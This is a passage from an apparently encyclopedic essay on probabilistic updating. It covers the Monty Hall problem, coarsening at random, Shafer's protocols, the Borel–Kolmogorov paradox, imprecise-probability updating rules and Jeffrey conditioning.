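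Jaeger changes the story so that the contestant has chosen door 1 but has not yet said so when the host opens door 3 to show a goat. The host had decided to do this regardless of where the car was, and flipped a coin to choose between the two doors with goats. He was choosing between doors 2 and 3 if the car is behind door 1, and between doors 1 and 3 if it is behind door 2. Either way, he opens door 3 with chance 1/2, so the condition holds and she gains nothing by switching.

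The theorem applies to one report at a time. A contestant looking at an open door 3 needs equal chances only for that report, but a statistician who wants to condition on U whatever the report turns out to be needs them for every report in O. If the host opens door 3 whenever he can, naive conditioning is right when he opens door 3 and badly wrong when he opens door 2. The chances are the contestant's own credences about the host, so if she is unsure of his habits, she should use the average of the values of q she thinks possible, weighted by her credence in each.

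Gill and colleagues stated CAR for every state in U, even those with probability 0, and wrongly claimed that this was equivalent to agreement with naive conditioning. Jaeger (2005), in *Ignorability for Categorical Data*, traced the error to a use of Bayes' rule on propositions of probability 0. Suppose that the contestant is certain that the car is not behind door 1, the door she picked. If the host opens door 3, the car must be behind door 2, and if he opens door 2, it must be behind door 3. Naive conditioning gets both cases right. But the stronger condition fails, because it would require that, if the car *were* behind door 1, the host would be certain to open door 3 and also certain to open door 2. Jaeger calls this condition strong CAR and the version restricted to live states weak CAR, and only weak CAR is equivalent to agreement.

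### Why no host can make the naive answer right for both doors

Changing the host's habits changes where the error occurs but doesn't remove it. Grünwald and Halpern prove that this must happen whenever there are just two possible reports, U₁ and U₂, and their overlap has a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose that CAR holds for both reports, and let c₁ and c₂ be the chances of hearing U₁ and U₂ in states where they are true. Some live state lies in the overlap, and there she hears one report or the other, so c₁ + c₂ = 1. Some live state also lies outside the overlap. Say that only U₁ is true there. She is then certain to hear U₁, so c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0. But then she could never hear U₂, which contradicts the assumption that both reports are possible.

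In Monty Hall, the overlap is the state in which the car is behind the contestant's own door. This state has probability 1/3, so no protocol can make the naive answer right for both doors. The same is true of the informant who must mention either a boy or a girl, and of the friend who must name the suit of an ace.

The proof uses a fact that covers any number of reports. If CAR holds for all of them, each report has the same chance of being made in every live state where it is true, and in every live state the chances of the true reports add up to 1. Conversely, any positive numbers, one for each report, that add up to 1 in this way in every live state give a protocol that satisfies CAR. So whether CAR can hold depends on whether a set of equations has a solution, and the probabilities of the states do not appear in those equations. Grünwald and Halpern find it remarkable that, once we fix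 which states are live and which reports are possible, either no protocol satisfies CAR or one does for every way of distributing probability over those states.

Jaeger uses the equations to derive a test that needs no arithmetic. If every report that is true in one live state is also true in another, and at least one more report is true in the second state, CAR cannot hold, because the chances of the reports in the second state would add up to more than 1. When the car is behind door 2, the only possible report is that the host opened door 3, but when it is behind door 1, the report could also be that he opened door 2, so CAR fails.

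Passing the test is not enough for CAR to hold, though. Suppose there are six possible reports. The first three are true in one state, and the last three in another. In each of three further states, exactly two reports are true, one from each group of three, and no report is true in more than one of these three states. This example passes the test because no state's list of true reports contains another's. But CAR cannot hold, because it requires the chances of the reports true in each state to add up to 1. Adding over the first two states gives a total of 2 for the six chances, while adding over the other three gives 3. Jaeger gives a general criterion that also rules out such cases, whereas Grünwald and Halpern gave only necessary conditions for CAR.

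### Questions, sensors and three overlapping reports

A protocol satisfies CAR if no two of its possible reports overlap. Only one report is then true in any given state, and the learner is sure to hear it, so CAR holds whatever the probabilities of the states are. Examples are the die roller's "even" or "odd" and a truthful yes or no to a question that the learner would have asked anyway. Grünwald and Halpern show that if two possible reports overlap, there is always a protocol that violates CAR, such as one on which the speaker always gives the same report when both are true.

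For overlapping reports, then, we need to know something about the protocol. In the most useful case, there are several sensors, each of which sorts all the states into non-overlapping sets and reports the set that contains the actual state. Someone picks a sensor independently of the state, and the learner hears its reading. In any state in U, the chance of hearing U is the total chance of picking a sensor that has U among its readings. This chance is the same for every state in U, so CAR holds.

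A host who opens door 2 or door 3 at random, even if that exposes the car, is picking one of two tests, "Is the car behind door 2?" or "Is the car behind door 3?", and showing the contestant the answer. This is why the naive answer is right for him but not for the ordinary host.

Jaeger's (2010) tutorial *Learning and Reasoning With Incomplete Data* gives a medical example. Some forms in a study record how many cigarettes a person smokes a day, and others record only packs, so that "one pack" means anything from 1 to 20 cigarettes. The readings "7" and "1 to 20" overlap, but this does no harm if which form a person fills in has nothing to do with how much they smoke. Jaeger also warns that some devices look like sensors but are not sensors in this sense. For example, a gauge might take the true whole number and report it give or take one. It reads "1 to 3" only when the true value is 2, so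 anyone who knows how the gauge works can work out the exact value, while naive conditioning would leave three candidates.

An experimenter can also choose sensors in steps. Gill and colleagues describe a procedure in which she asks a question about the state, uses the answer to decide what to ask next, stops at some point and reports everything she has learned. Her choices may depend on chance and on the answers so far, but on nothing else about the state. They proved that the result always satisfies CAR, and Jaeger showed that independently chosen sensors can produce any result this procedure can.

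Yet sensors do not exhaust the possibilities. Suppose that there are three possible reports and that exactly two of them are always true. Let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be their chances. Each state makes a different pair true, so if all three states are live, CAR requires

c₁ + c₂ = 1, c₂ + c₃ = 1 and c₁ + c₃ = 1.

The only solution is 1/2 for each, so whichever two reports are true, the learner must hear each of them half the time. Jaeger's host who opens a door before the contestant has spoken is an example, with the reports "not behind door 1", "not behind door 2" and "not behind door 3". His protocol works for any initial probabilities. If the car is behind doors 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and he opens door 3, the probabilities for doors 1 and 2 become 3/5 and 2/5, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2.

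No independently chosen sensor could produce these three reports. A sensor that sometimes reads "not behind door 3" must read something else when the car is behind door 3, and the only reading that does not overlap with the first is "behind door 3", which the contestant never hears. Grünwald and Halpern avoid this problem by letting the host discard readings. He picks one of the three doors at random, out of sight, and looks behind it. If he finds a goat he shows it, and if he finds the car he shuts the door and picks again. Slides by Gill and Grünwald, titled *Algorithmic + Geometric characterization of CAR*, give a more natural case, a "forgetful" quiz player. Suppose that she picks a door at random, the ordinary coin-flipping host opens another, and she then forgets which of the two closed doors was hers. If the car is behind door 1, the host opens door 3 when she picked door 2 (chance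 1/3), or when she picked door 1 and the coin fell that way (1/6). The total is 1/2, and by symmetry it is also 1/2 if the car is behind door 2, so for her the two closed doors are equally likely.

The early host's coin has to be exactly fair. Suppose it is biased, so that he opens the lower-numbered of the two goat doors with probability 0.6. He then opens door 2 with probability 0.6 if the car is behind door 1 and 0.4 if it is behind door 3. If the doors started out equally likely, then when she sees door 2 open, door 1 has probability 0.6, not 1/2. Jaeger calls a procedure robust if it satisfies CAR whatever the probabilities of its random steps, and he proved that the robust procedures are exactly those with an independently chosen sensor. Statisticians call this condition *coarsening completely at random* and had often thought it unrealistically strong, but Jaeger concludes that it is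 arguably the most reasonable assumption of all.

Gill and Grünwald (2008), in *An Algorithmic and a Geometric Characterization of Coarsening at Random*, disagree with Jaeger about what counts as robust. They describe a procedure that yields every protocol satisfying strong CAR and no others. It takes a collection of reports, exactly k of which are true in each state, and picks uniformly among the k true ones. A single sensor has k = 1, and the three-door host has k = 2. The procedure can also choose at random among several such collections, provided that the choice does not depend on the state. Gill and Grünwald argue that a fair coin is a natural object, so a procedure that needs one is not delicately tuned, whereas Jaeger thinks someone could easily bend the coin. The dispute makes little difference in practice, because the k that the procedure needs can grow exponentially with the number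 of states, and Gill and Grünwald agree that protocols satisfying CAR without an independent sensor will be very rare.

### Records that go missing

Although the condition is hard to meet, statisticians use it often because their data often have gaps, and in some of those cases it is a plausible assumption. Suppose two clinics each have 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are ill and 800 are well at a follow-up examination, and each clinic is missing 180 of the records. In the first, a careless clerk loses 18 percent of the records regardless of what they contain. In the second, half of the ill patients never turn up, compared with a tenth of those who are well.

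| Why records are missing | Ill, on record | Well, on record | Missing | Ill among those on record | Ill among the missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless clerk | 164 | 656 | 180 | 20% | 20% |
| Ill patients stay at home | 100 | 720 | 180 | 12% | 56% |

A missing record corresponds to the report that the patient is either ill or well. Everyone knew that already, so conditioning on it leaves the probability of illness at 20 percent. That is correct for the first clinic, where an ill patient's record is as likely to be missing as anyone else's. It is badly wrong for the second, where the report's content is trivial but the fact that one received that report nearly triples the probability that the patient is ill. An analyst who drops the missing records will also put the second clinic's rate of illness at 12 percent when it is 20.

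Jaeger's tutorial illustrates this with ten coin tosses, of which four came up heads, two came up tails and four have no result. The natural estimate of the chance of heads is 2/3, which is reasonable if the missing coins rolled off the table. But suppose the coin is an Irish euro and one observer left a blank whenever he saw the harp, because he didn't know whether it was heads or tails. All four blanks are then harps, and the true count of heads is either eight or four out of ten.

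Conditioning on the observed data can be correct even when other data are missing for reasons related to a patient's health. In an example from Jaeger's 2011 paper, a doctor gives every patient one test and gives a second only to those who are positive on the first. Whether the second result is missing depends only on the first result, which is recorded. The three possible records (negative on the first; positive then negative; positive on both) don't overlap, so CAR holds. Trials in which patients drop out for their own reasons are more worrying. Grünwald and Halpern mention a real study in which physicians judged that the drug's effect on the dropouts was very different from its effect on the patients who stayed.

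### "CAR is everything" and "sometimes CAR is nothing"

An analyst can't tell from the data which clinic they are dealing with. The analyst of the second clinic sees 100 ill patients, 720 well ones and 180 gaps. Those figures fit perfectly with a clinic in which about 12 percent of patients are ill and a clerk loses 18 percent of the records at random. Gill and colleagues proved a general result, which they call "CAR is everything". When the number of states is finite, whatever the frequencies of the reports, some distribution over the states, together with some protocol that satisfies CAR, would produce exactly those frequencies.

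Grünwald and Halpern answer with "sometimes CAR is nothing". Someone might watch thousands of games of Monty Hall in which the contestant always picks door 1, note only which door the host opens, and find that it is door 2 half the time and door 3 half the time. By the theorem of Gill and colleagues, some distribution that satisfies CAR must fit these figures. In one such distribution, the car is always behind door 1 and the host flips a coin. In another, which satisfies only weak CAR, the car is never behind door 1 and is equally often behind the other two. By the two-report result, even weak CAR requires that the car be always behind door 1 or never behind it. Anyone who thinks that the car is sometimes behind door 1 and sometimes not must therefore reject CAR. The slogans are compatible, because Gill and colleagues asked whether the reports alone can refute CAR, and Grünwald and Halpern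 asked whether CAR can hold without giving probability 0 to states that we believe to be possible.

What we know about the states can therefore make CAR testable. Jaeger's tutorial has thirteen incomplete records about two yes-or-no facts, A and B. Six report only that A holds, three that A and B have the same answer, three that they have different answers, and one that A fails and B holds. If both facts fail, the only true report is "same answer". If both hold, "A holds" is true as well. Because the second state has all the true reports of the first and one more, CAR requires one of the two states to have probability 0. This is possible if the probabilities of the states are unrestricted. Jaeger gives a solution in which both facts hold with probability 7/14, only A with 5/14, only B with 2/14, and neither with 0. But if we also assume that A and B are independent, the probability that neither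 holds, or that both hold, can be 0 only if one of the facts always holds or never does. In the records, A sometimes holds and sometimes fails, and B sometimes holds, so the only possibility left is that B always holds, and CAR is false if we know that B sometimes fails.

The slogan also does not extend to every problem with infinitely many states. Cator's *On the testability of the CAR assumption* shows that current status data can sometimes refute CAR. Such data arise, for example, when a doctor examines each patient once and notes only whether a disease has begun by that date. The paper also confirms that right-censored data, where each patient is followed until either the event happens or the follow-up ends, cannot refute CAR.

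In the usual finite case, the evidence for CAR has to come from knowledge of how the reports arise, such as an interview with the clerk. Grünwald and Halpern also point to a Bayesian method that Robins developed with Andrea Rotnitzky and Daniel Scharfstein for analysts who have only a rough idea of how the reports arise. It has a parameter that measures how far the protocol departs from CAR, with 0 meaning no departure, and the analyst spreads her credence over its possible values.

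## Must one list in advance everything one might have learned?

When the host in Monty Hall opens door 3, the contestant knows that he might have opened door 2 instead and that he would never have opened door 1. In everyday life, people seldom have such a list of what they might have learned. When a neighbour mentions that the corner shop has closed, nobody has worked out beforehand what else the neighbour might have said. In 2021 Shafer restated a view he first published in 1985, that conditioning on U is legitimate only if a protocol had already singled out U as one of the things one might learn. If he is right, conditionalization covers much less of human learning than people suppose.

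Shafer's reason concerns an argument for the rule that goes back to Thomas Bayes. According to Shafer's *MathTheoryofEvidence turns 40* (2016), Bayes treated two cases. In the first, a game settles U before V, and its rules fix the probability of V once U has happened. Shafer accepts the ratio in this case. In the second, V has already happened or failed to happen when someone learns U. Bayes considered a bet on V that is called off if U is false, and took its fair price to be the right credence in V for a person who has learned U. Shafer objects that this step also requires us to judge that learning U was independent of the uncertainties in the bet, and that we cannot get this judgement from a formula.

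In Monty Hall the judgement would be wrong. Suppose that a ticket costs 1/2, pays 1 if the car is behind door 1, and refunds its price if the car is behind door 3. Before the host does anything, the price is fair, because doors 1 and 2 are equally likely. Now the host, who flips a coin when he has a choice, opens door 3. The ticket is worth only 1/3, so its owner has an expected loss of 1/6. If he had opened door 2, she would have gained 1/2 with probability 1/3 and otherwise got her money back, for an average gain of 1/6. The loss and the gain are equally likely and cancel out, which is why the price was fair beforehand. But once door 3 is open, 1/2 is too much to pay for the ticket.

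### Three yes-or-no answers

Shafer pictures a protocol as a tree that branches each time the learner finds something out. Suppose she will get three yes-or-no answers in a fixed order. There are eight possible sequences of answers. Each proposition about the answers corresponds to a set of sequences, so there are 2⁸, or 256, propositions. But the tree has only 15 points: one at the start, two after the first answer, four after the second and eight after the third. At each point she knows all the answers so far and nothing about the rest.

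The other 241 propositions can never be her total evidence, though she may well know that some of them are true. For example, "the second answer was yes" can't be, because by the time she knows it she also knows the first answer. Neither can "at least one of the first two answers was yes". If those answers say whether the older and the younger of two children are boys, this is what Mr. Smith says about his children in the well-known puzzle. The gap widens quickly as the number of answers grows. With ten answers, the tree has 2,047 points, while the number of propositions has 309 digits.

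If every sequence has positive probability, P(V given U) is defined for every proposition U except the impossible one. But the question of what to believe on learning U and nothing stronger arises for only 15 of these propositions. Shafer concludes that it is an illusion to think one has a method for updating on every proposition.

### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians commonly answer that one should condition on everything one has learned, including the fact that one learned it, as the contestant in Monty Hall must. Shafer replies that this concedes his point, because the possibilities to which a person gives credence must then specify what she will and will not learn at every moment. The Bayesian therefore needs a protocol too and has merely left it implicit. He calls this "deceptive", because often nobody can write down a probability model of a person's entire process of learning, and this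 becomes obvious once someone asks for one.

Grünwald and Halpern give an example in which it is hard even to begin such a list. In a problem from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a soldier named Judy Benjamin is lost in a region with four equally likely quarters, two in Blue territory and two in Red. She radios headquarters. The officer can't be sure where she is, but tells her, before the radio gives out, that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in one particular quarter of it. The naive space has only four states. To build the sophisticated space, Judy would need to list everything headquarters might have said and the circumstances in which they would have said it. Grünwald and Halpern point out that she would almost certainly have had no such space in mind before she called, and could not have known what form it should take until she heard the answer.

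Shafer is right that people rarely have the complete list, but the calculation doesn't require it. To correct the naive answer, someone who has heard U needs only the chance of hearing it in each state in which it is true. The contestant needs two such chances, one for door 1 and one for door 2, and could use them even if she had never considered any other report. A protocol with just two possibilities, hearing this remark or not hearing it, is therefore enough. She still needs a view about how likely the remark was in each state, though, and she usually has to form it after hearing the remark.

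### News nobody expected

Prisoner A was wrong to be cheered by the news that B would die if he had asked the warden for a name. He may have been right if the warden told him without being asked, as Loschi, Iglesias and Wechsler (2006) argue in *Unpredictability, Probability Updating and the Three Prisoners Paradox*. They agree that a prisoner who planned to ask should use the sophisticated space, but a prisoner who never expected any news has only the naive space in mind. If he becomes certain that B will die, and keeps his old credences conditional on that, he should raise his credence that he will live to 1/2. They conclude that a prisoner who gets the news unexpectedly is always right to be pleased.

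This goes too far, because the surprise gives him no reason to keep those conditional credences. Imagine two wardens, each of whom stops at A's cell unasked and says that B will die. The first picks one of the two doomed men at random and would have told A of his own death just as readily. He names B half the time if A is to live and half the time if C is to live, so A's chance of living is now 1/2. The second would never tell a man that he is about to die. He names B half the time if A is to live, but always if C is to live, so A's chance stays at 1/3. Both wardens surprise A equally. Since most people would guess that the warden is of the second kind, an unexpected visit should not raise A's credence that he will live by much.

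Loschi and colleagues also consider a prisoner who decides to ask only after he has settled his credences. He can enlarge his space at that point by a method that the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell called superconditioning, which looks for a larger space in which ordinary conditioning leads from the old credences to the new ones. With finitely many states, such a space always exists unless the change gives credence to a state that had none before. Suppose that A's credences about who would live went, for no good reason, from 1/3 for each man to 0.7 for himself, 0.1 for B and 0.2 for C. He could say he had heard a remark that was certain if he was to live, had chance 1/7 if B was, and 2/7 if C was. Conditioning on that remark gives exactly his new credences.

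"Condition on everything you learned" rules out almost nothing if one may write the protocol afterwards. A protocol written in advance, as in a planned experiment, does constrain the learner. For unplanned news, the only constraint is that the chances she assigns to the remark be reasonable, which is a matter of judgement.

In 1992 Shafer was willing to accept such judgements. He observed that outside planned experiments, Bayesians divide up their evidence after the event, using some of it to set prior probabilities and conditioning on the rest, instead of conditioning on information as it arrives. In most serious Bayesian studies, the search for evidence about the priors starts after the "new" evidence is in. He thought such an argument could still persuade, as an imperfect analogy with a game of chance, provided that neither the analyst's choice of what to condition on nor the source of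 the information was systematically biased. The guard in the prisoners' story is a biased source because his answer never removes A from the candidates.

Shafer wanted to say more exactly what "no systematic bias" means. He wrote that the obvious way would be to suppose that something picks a partition at random and reports which part contains the truth. This is the independently chosen sensor, and he saw that specifying it would recreate the protocol that was supposed to be missing. A person who conditions on an unexpected remark without a protocol is betting that the remark reached her much as a sensor's reading would have. The bet is often good for a neighbour's remark about a shop but bad for a salesman's remark about a car.

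### Learning something that had probability zero

The ratio P(V and U)/P(U) is undefined when P(U) is 0, and such cases also raise the question of what else one might have learned. Suppose a computer picks two numbers, X and Y, independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Let V be the proposition that X is more than 1/2, which has probability 1/2. Someone then learns U, the proposition that X = Y. The possible pairs (X, Y) form a square, and the pairs with X = Y form its diagonal. The diagonal has no area, so P(U) is 0 and the ratio is 0/0.

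A natural remedy is to replace the diagonal with a thin region around it, which has positive probability, and see what happens as the region shrinks, but there is more than one way to do this.

- An instrument measures the difference X − Y and reads 0, to within some small error. The pairs that fit the reading form a strip of constant width along the diagonal. Half of the strip lies where X is more than 1/2, apart from a slight effect at the corners that vanishes as the error shrinks. So the probability of V is 1/2.
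- An instrument measures the ratio Y/X and reads 1, to within some small error. If the error is 1 percent, Y lies between 0.99X and 1.01X, which is a range of 0.002 when X is 0.1 and of 0.018 when X is 0.9. The pairs form a wedge that widens from the corner at zero, and three quarters of its area lies where X is more than 1/2. So the probability of V is 3/4.

Both instruments reveal that X = Y, but they give different probabilities for V. Neither is a mistake, as one can check by averaging the probability of V over all the readings each instrument might have given. The average is 1/2 for both. With the second instrument, V has probability 3/4 whenever the ratio is 1 or less, but X can't be above 1/2 when the ratio is 2 or more, which lowers the average. The two instruments differ in the readings they might have given instead. Each possible difference corresponds to a line parallel to the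 diagonal, and each possible ratio corresponds to a line from the corner. The diagonal belongs to both families.

The classic version is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Someone picks a point at random on the surface of a globe, so that regions of equal area have equal probability. Given that the point lies on a particular great circle, how likely is it to lie on a particular arc of that circle? By symmetry, arcs of equal length seem equally likely, and shrinking a band of latitudes around the equator gives this answer. But any great circle can be treated either as an equator or as a pair of opposite lines of longitude, and the second treatment gives a different answer. A thin slice around the Greenwich meridian is widest at the equator and narrows to nothing at the poles, so more of its area lies near the equator. However thin the slice is, the probability that a point in it lies within 30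 degrees of the equator is 1/2. If equal arcs were equally likely, it would be 60/180, or 1/3.

Kolmogorov's answer, in his 1933 book on the foundations of probability, was that one can't sensibly ask for a probability given a single proposition of probability 0. One has to say which family of alternatives the proposition comes from. Let T be a quantity such as the difference, the ratio or the longitude. The conditional probability of V is then a function f that gives a number f(t) for each possible value t of T. It must satisfy one requirement. For any set B of values,

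P(V and T is in B) = the integral of f(t) over B, weighted by the probability distribution of T.

When T has only a few values, each with positive probability, this definition gives the ordinary ratio. In other cases it gives different functions for the difference and for the ratio, which yield 1/2 and 3/4 on the diagonal. But the definition constrains f only through its integrals over sets of values, and changing f at a single t of probability zero leaves every integral the same. So specifying the family does not determine the probability given one exact reading. Requiring f to be continuous as well gives 1/2 and 3/4.

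*Conditioning using conditional expectations* treats Kolmogorov's theory as the proper device for conditioning and regards its clash with intuition as only apparent. The paper points out that the theory allows conditioning on events of probability 0 and can be used to calculate the probabilities in the paradox. Rescorla defends Kolmogorov's dependence on the family by comparing it with Gottlob Frege's puzzles about names. A person can have different credences about the morning star and the evening star, although both are the planet Venus. Similarly, he argues, how a person represents a great circle can reasonably affect her credences about it.

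The comparison with the morning star and the evening star helps up to a point. Someone who learns that they are the same has to bring her two credences together, but someone who proves that "the difference is 0" and "the ratio is 1" describe the same line still has two answers, and she needs to know which instrument was used. The puzzle may also concern more than how people represent things. Meehan and Zhang (2020), in *The Borel-Kolmogorov paradox is your paradox too*, argue that it arises in the physical sciences for objective chance, as when a projectile is about to hit an obstacle and the collision is a chancy process. They think everyone faces the puzzle, whatever mathematics they prefer for conditional probability, and propose a treatment modelled on how scientists have handled such cases. If they are right, a solution that appeals only to how a person thinks about an event is incomplete.

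For credences, the difficulty comes mostly from idealization. Real instruments have limited precision, so a real reading covers a region with positive probability, and the ratio formula applies once we know the region's shape. In Hájek's example, a dart has landed on one of two marked points on a line. Giving each point probability 1/2, which seemed sensible, is right if the dart was located to within the same distance at either point. But if the points are at 0.2 and 0.8 on a line of length 1, and the instrument is accurate to 1 percent of the reading, the interval around 0.8 is four times as wide as the one around 0.2. The probabilities are then 4/5 for the point at 0.8 and 1/5 for the point at 0.2.

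### When the protocol is unknown

A contestant can know every report the host might give and still not know how he chooses between them. As before, let q be the chance that he opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1. After he opens door 3, the probability that the car is behind door 1 is then q/(1 + q). One can assume a value for q, such as 1/2, or allow q to be anything from 0 to 1 and represent one's uncertainty by the set of all probability distributions that fit the story. The theory of *imprecise probability* studies such sets. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng 2017) applies it to the three prisoners, and the numbers are the same for the doors.

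Before the host opens a door, every distribution in the set gives door 1 probability 1/3. When he opens door 3, the obvious procedure is to condition every distribution on his doing so, which statisticians call the generalized Bayes rule. The probability of door 1 then ranges from 0 to 1/2 as q runs from 0 to 1, and by symmetry it has the same range if he opens door 2. The contestant therefore starts with a probability of exactly 1/3 and knows that, whichever door he opens, she will end up with a range from 0 to 1/2. This is called *dilation*: every possible observation makes a probability less definite.

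It is odd that information should be certain to leave a person knowing less. Part of the oddness comes from treating the two ranges as if they were independent. Write x for the probability of door 1 after door 3 opens, and y for its probability after door 2 opens. For any one host,

y = (1 − 2x)/(2 − 3x).

The host who gives x its highest value, 1/2, gives y its lowest, 0, and vice versa. Stating the two ranges separately doesn't show that no host makes both x and y high or both low.

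Gong and Meng compare two other rules that statisticians have proposed for sets of probabilities. Dempster's rule divides the largest possible probability of V and U together by the largest possible probability of U, where U is the proposition that the host opens the door in question. The geometric rule does the same with the smallest possible probabilities.

| Rule | Door 1, if door 3 opens | Door 1, if door 2 opens |
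|---|---|---|
| Assume that the host flips a fair coin | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Generalized Bayes rule | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| Dempster's rule | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Geometric rule | 0 | 0 |

Dempster's rule in effect takes q to be 1 when door 3 opens and 0 when door 2 opens, so it repeats the delighted prisoner's mistake. It also leads to a sure loss. A contestant who follows it is willing to pay 2/3 at the start for a ticket that pays 1 if the car is *not* behind door 1. Whichever door then opens, she is willing to pay 1/2 for a ticket that pays 1 if the car *is* behind door 1. The two tickets cost her 7/6 and together always pay exactly 1, so she loses 1/6. The geometric rule leads to a sure loss in a similar way. Gong and Meng prove that the generalized Bayes rule never does, though it can cause dilation. Dempster's rule is part of the theory of evidence that Shafer built on Dempster's work, and he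 recommends that theory as one of the tools for unanticipated evidence. Giving up conditioning therefore does not in itself make the protocol unnecessary.

How bad dilation is depends on what the range of probabilities represents. Gong and Meng think it is troubling if the range is an estimate of some true probability, since evidence is supposed to narrow an estimate. If the two ends are the prices at which a person will bet, a wider range only means she turns down more bets, and nobody can exploit her for that.

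Gong and Meng also use a story from Gelman to connect dilation with protocols. The world's greatest boxer is to fight the world's greatest wrestler, and nobody has any idea who will win. Someone also tosses a fair coin. A witness then reports that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Under the generalized Bayes rule, the probability of heads goes from 1/2 to anything between 0 and 1, and it would do the same if the witness had reported a mismatch. This is reasonable if the witness happened to see both events and noticed that they matched, because nothing in the story limits how the two might be related. But if he means that the coin somehow decides the fight, the boxer's chance of winning should become 1/2 and the probability of heads should stay at 1/2. Gong and Meng think that each updating rule depends on an unstated assumption of this sort about what the witness might have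 said, which is Shafer's point about protocols.

### Acting without knowing the protocol

Often a person needs a decision more than a credence. The *minimax* criterion recommends the action with the best result in the worst case. If the contestant decides before the show to switch whichever door opens, she wins exactly when her first pick was wrong, which has probability 2/3 whatever q is. No strategy can guarantee more, because no strategy does better than 2/3 against a host who flips a fair coin. So minimax recommends switching.

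Minimax can lead to worse predictions if one applies it after conditioning rather than before. Grünwald and Halpern (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, describe someone who must predict whether Y will be 0 or 1. She knows that Y is 1 with probability 2/3. She will first see X, which is also 0 or 1, but has no idea how it is related to Y. Before she sees X, the minimax plan is to ignore it and predict 1, which is wrong a third of the time. When she sees X, she conditions every joint distribution she considers possible on its value. Since X may be related to Y in any way, the probability that Y is 1 could now be anything from 0 to 1. The minimax choice is then to flip a coin, which is wrong half the time. She knows in advance that she will abandon her plan whichever value of X she sees.

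Grünwald and Halpern explain the change of mind by imagining a bookie who wants her to lose. If the bookie must choose a distribution before anyone sees X, her original plan is right, and it remains right after she sees X. If he may choose after seeing X, he can make better use of the information than she can, so the coin flip is right. They conclude that there is no inconsistency, provided she is clear about which game she is playing. In real life there is usually no bookie, and the first game seems the better model, because whatever connects X to Y was there before she looked and doesn't change in response to what she sees.

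In Monty Hall, the timing affects only how much the contestant can guarantee. Once door 3 is open, door 2 has a probability between 1/2 and 1, so switching wins at least half the time and staying might never win. She should still switch, but if she considers only the open door, she can't guarantee herself a 2/3 chance of winning.

van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Probability Updating*, extend the approach from actions to credences. They imagine a quizmaster who chooses what to reveal and a contestant who responds by stating a probability for each possibility. A score then penalizes her for being far from the truth. One simple score is the squared difference between her credence in door 1 and the truth, which counts as 1 if the car is there and 0 if it is not. If she says 1/3 whichever door opens, her average penalty is

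1/3 × (2/3)² + 2/3 × (1/3)² = 2/9,

whatever the host's habits. If she says 1/2 each time, it is 1/4. If she gambles that q is 1, and so says 1/2 when door 3 opens and 0 when door 2 opens, her average penalty is only 1/6 if she is right, but 5/12 if q is really 0. Against a host who flips a fair coin, nothing beats 2/9. So 1/3 is the best answer in the worst case, and vos Savant's number needs no assumption about the host after all, if what one wants is protection against him.

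The method also works where the host has more choices. Suppose someone rolls a fair die and must say either "it is one of 1, 2, 3 and 4" or "it is one of 3, 4, 5 and 6". Both statements are true if he rolls a 3 or a 4, and nobody knows which he will then make. If he makes the first statement, naive conditioning gives 1/4 to each number from 1 to 4. For a score based on logarithms, the worst-case answer gives 1/3 each to 1 and 2, and 1/6 each to 3 and 4, which are the probabilities one would get if he flipped a fair coin whenever he had a choice. Van Ommen and colleagues find that answers like this one have a property they call reverse CAR. While CAR requires each report to be equally likely in every state that fits it, reverse CAR requires each state to have the same probability after every report that fits it. The 3 has probability 1/6 whichever statement he makes, just as door 1 has probability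 1/3 whichever door the host opens.

It is less clear that a person should adopt these numbers as credences. In games like Monty Hall, where each report leaves two possibilities, van Ommen and colleagues show that the same answer is best for a wide range of scores, so it does not depend on what the contestant will use it for. But in some very similar games the logarithmic score and the squared score give different answers, and a credence should not depend on how someone will score it. They also note that their results amount to recommending particular prior credences about how the quizmaster chooses. In Monty Hall, the recommended prior is that he tosses a fair coin when he could open either door, which a Bayesian with no reason to favour either door would probably have assumed anyway.

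## Learning that changes more than the credence in U

A contestant who sees door 3 open can state what she has learned, even if she has no idea how the host chose the door. What we learn through perception is often harder to state. A person may become certain of U and at the same time change her mind about *how* U is likely to be true, without being able to say what she saw that changed it. Her old P(V given U) can then be the wrong credence to adopt in V, even if U is the strongest proposition she has become certain of.

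Rescorla gives a numerical example, which can be explained using the vase he describes elsewhere in the same paper. Before she looks, someone has credence 1/4 that a vase is blue, 1/4 that it is green and 1/2 that it is some other colour. Let V be the proposition that the vase is green *and* a coin tossed out of her sight landed heads. The probability of V is 1/2 given that the vase is green, and 0 given any other colour. She now glimpses the vase in dim light, rules out the other colours, and becomes 99 percent sure that it is green and 1 percent sure that it is blue.

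The strongest proposition she has become certain of is U, that the vase is blue or green. Conditioning on U would set her credence in V to her old P(V given U), which is (1/8)/(1/2) = 1/4. But she is now almost sure that the vase is green, and the coin is fair, so her credence in V should be close to 1/2. Conditioning on U would also make her think blue as likely as green, even though the vase looked green.

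Jeffrey's rule, which we met as a weighted average in the case of the two actors, deals with this. Let U₁, …, Uₙ be a partition, and suppose that experience changes a person's credences in its members to Q(U₁), …, Q(Uₙ). For any V, her new credence should be

Q(V) = P(V given U₁) × Q(U₁) + … + P(V given Uₙ) × Q(Uₙ).

For the vase, this is 0 × 1/100 + 1/2 × 99/100 + 0 × 0 = 99/200. By the laws of probability, the same equation holds with her *new* conditional probabilities in place of the old ones, so the rule gives the right answer when learning is rigid for every member of the partition. If one member gets credence 1, the rule becomes ordinary conditionalization on that member.

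### When certainty in U is the only cause

Rescorla thinks that most statements of conditionalization mishandle the vase because they depend only on what a person has become certain of, and not on what caused the rest of her credences to change. In his formulation, if whatever affected her did so only by changing her credences in the members of a partition, and she ends up certain of one member, she should condition on it.

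He mentions a whole partition, not just U, because she can become certain of something indirectly. Suppose one friend convinces her that the vase isn't blue and another convinces her that it isn't any other colour except green, so she infers that it is green. She should condition on its being green, although the change in her credences didn't begin with her becoming certain of that. The requirement that nothing else affect her credences covers a different case. Suppose a guru whom she trusts completely tells her that the vase is blue or green just as she glimpses it. She becomes certain of U, but she should not condition on U, because the glimpse has also affected her credences.

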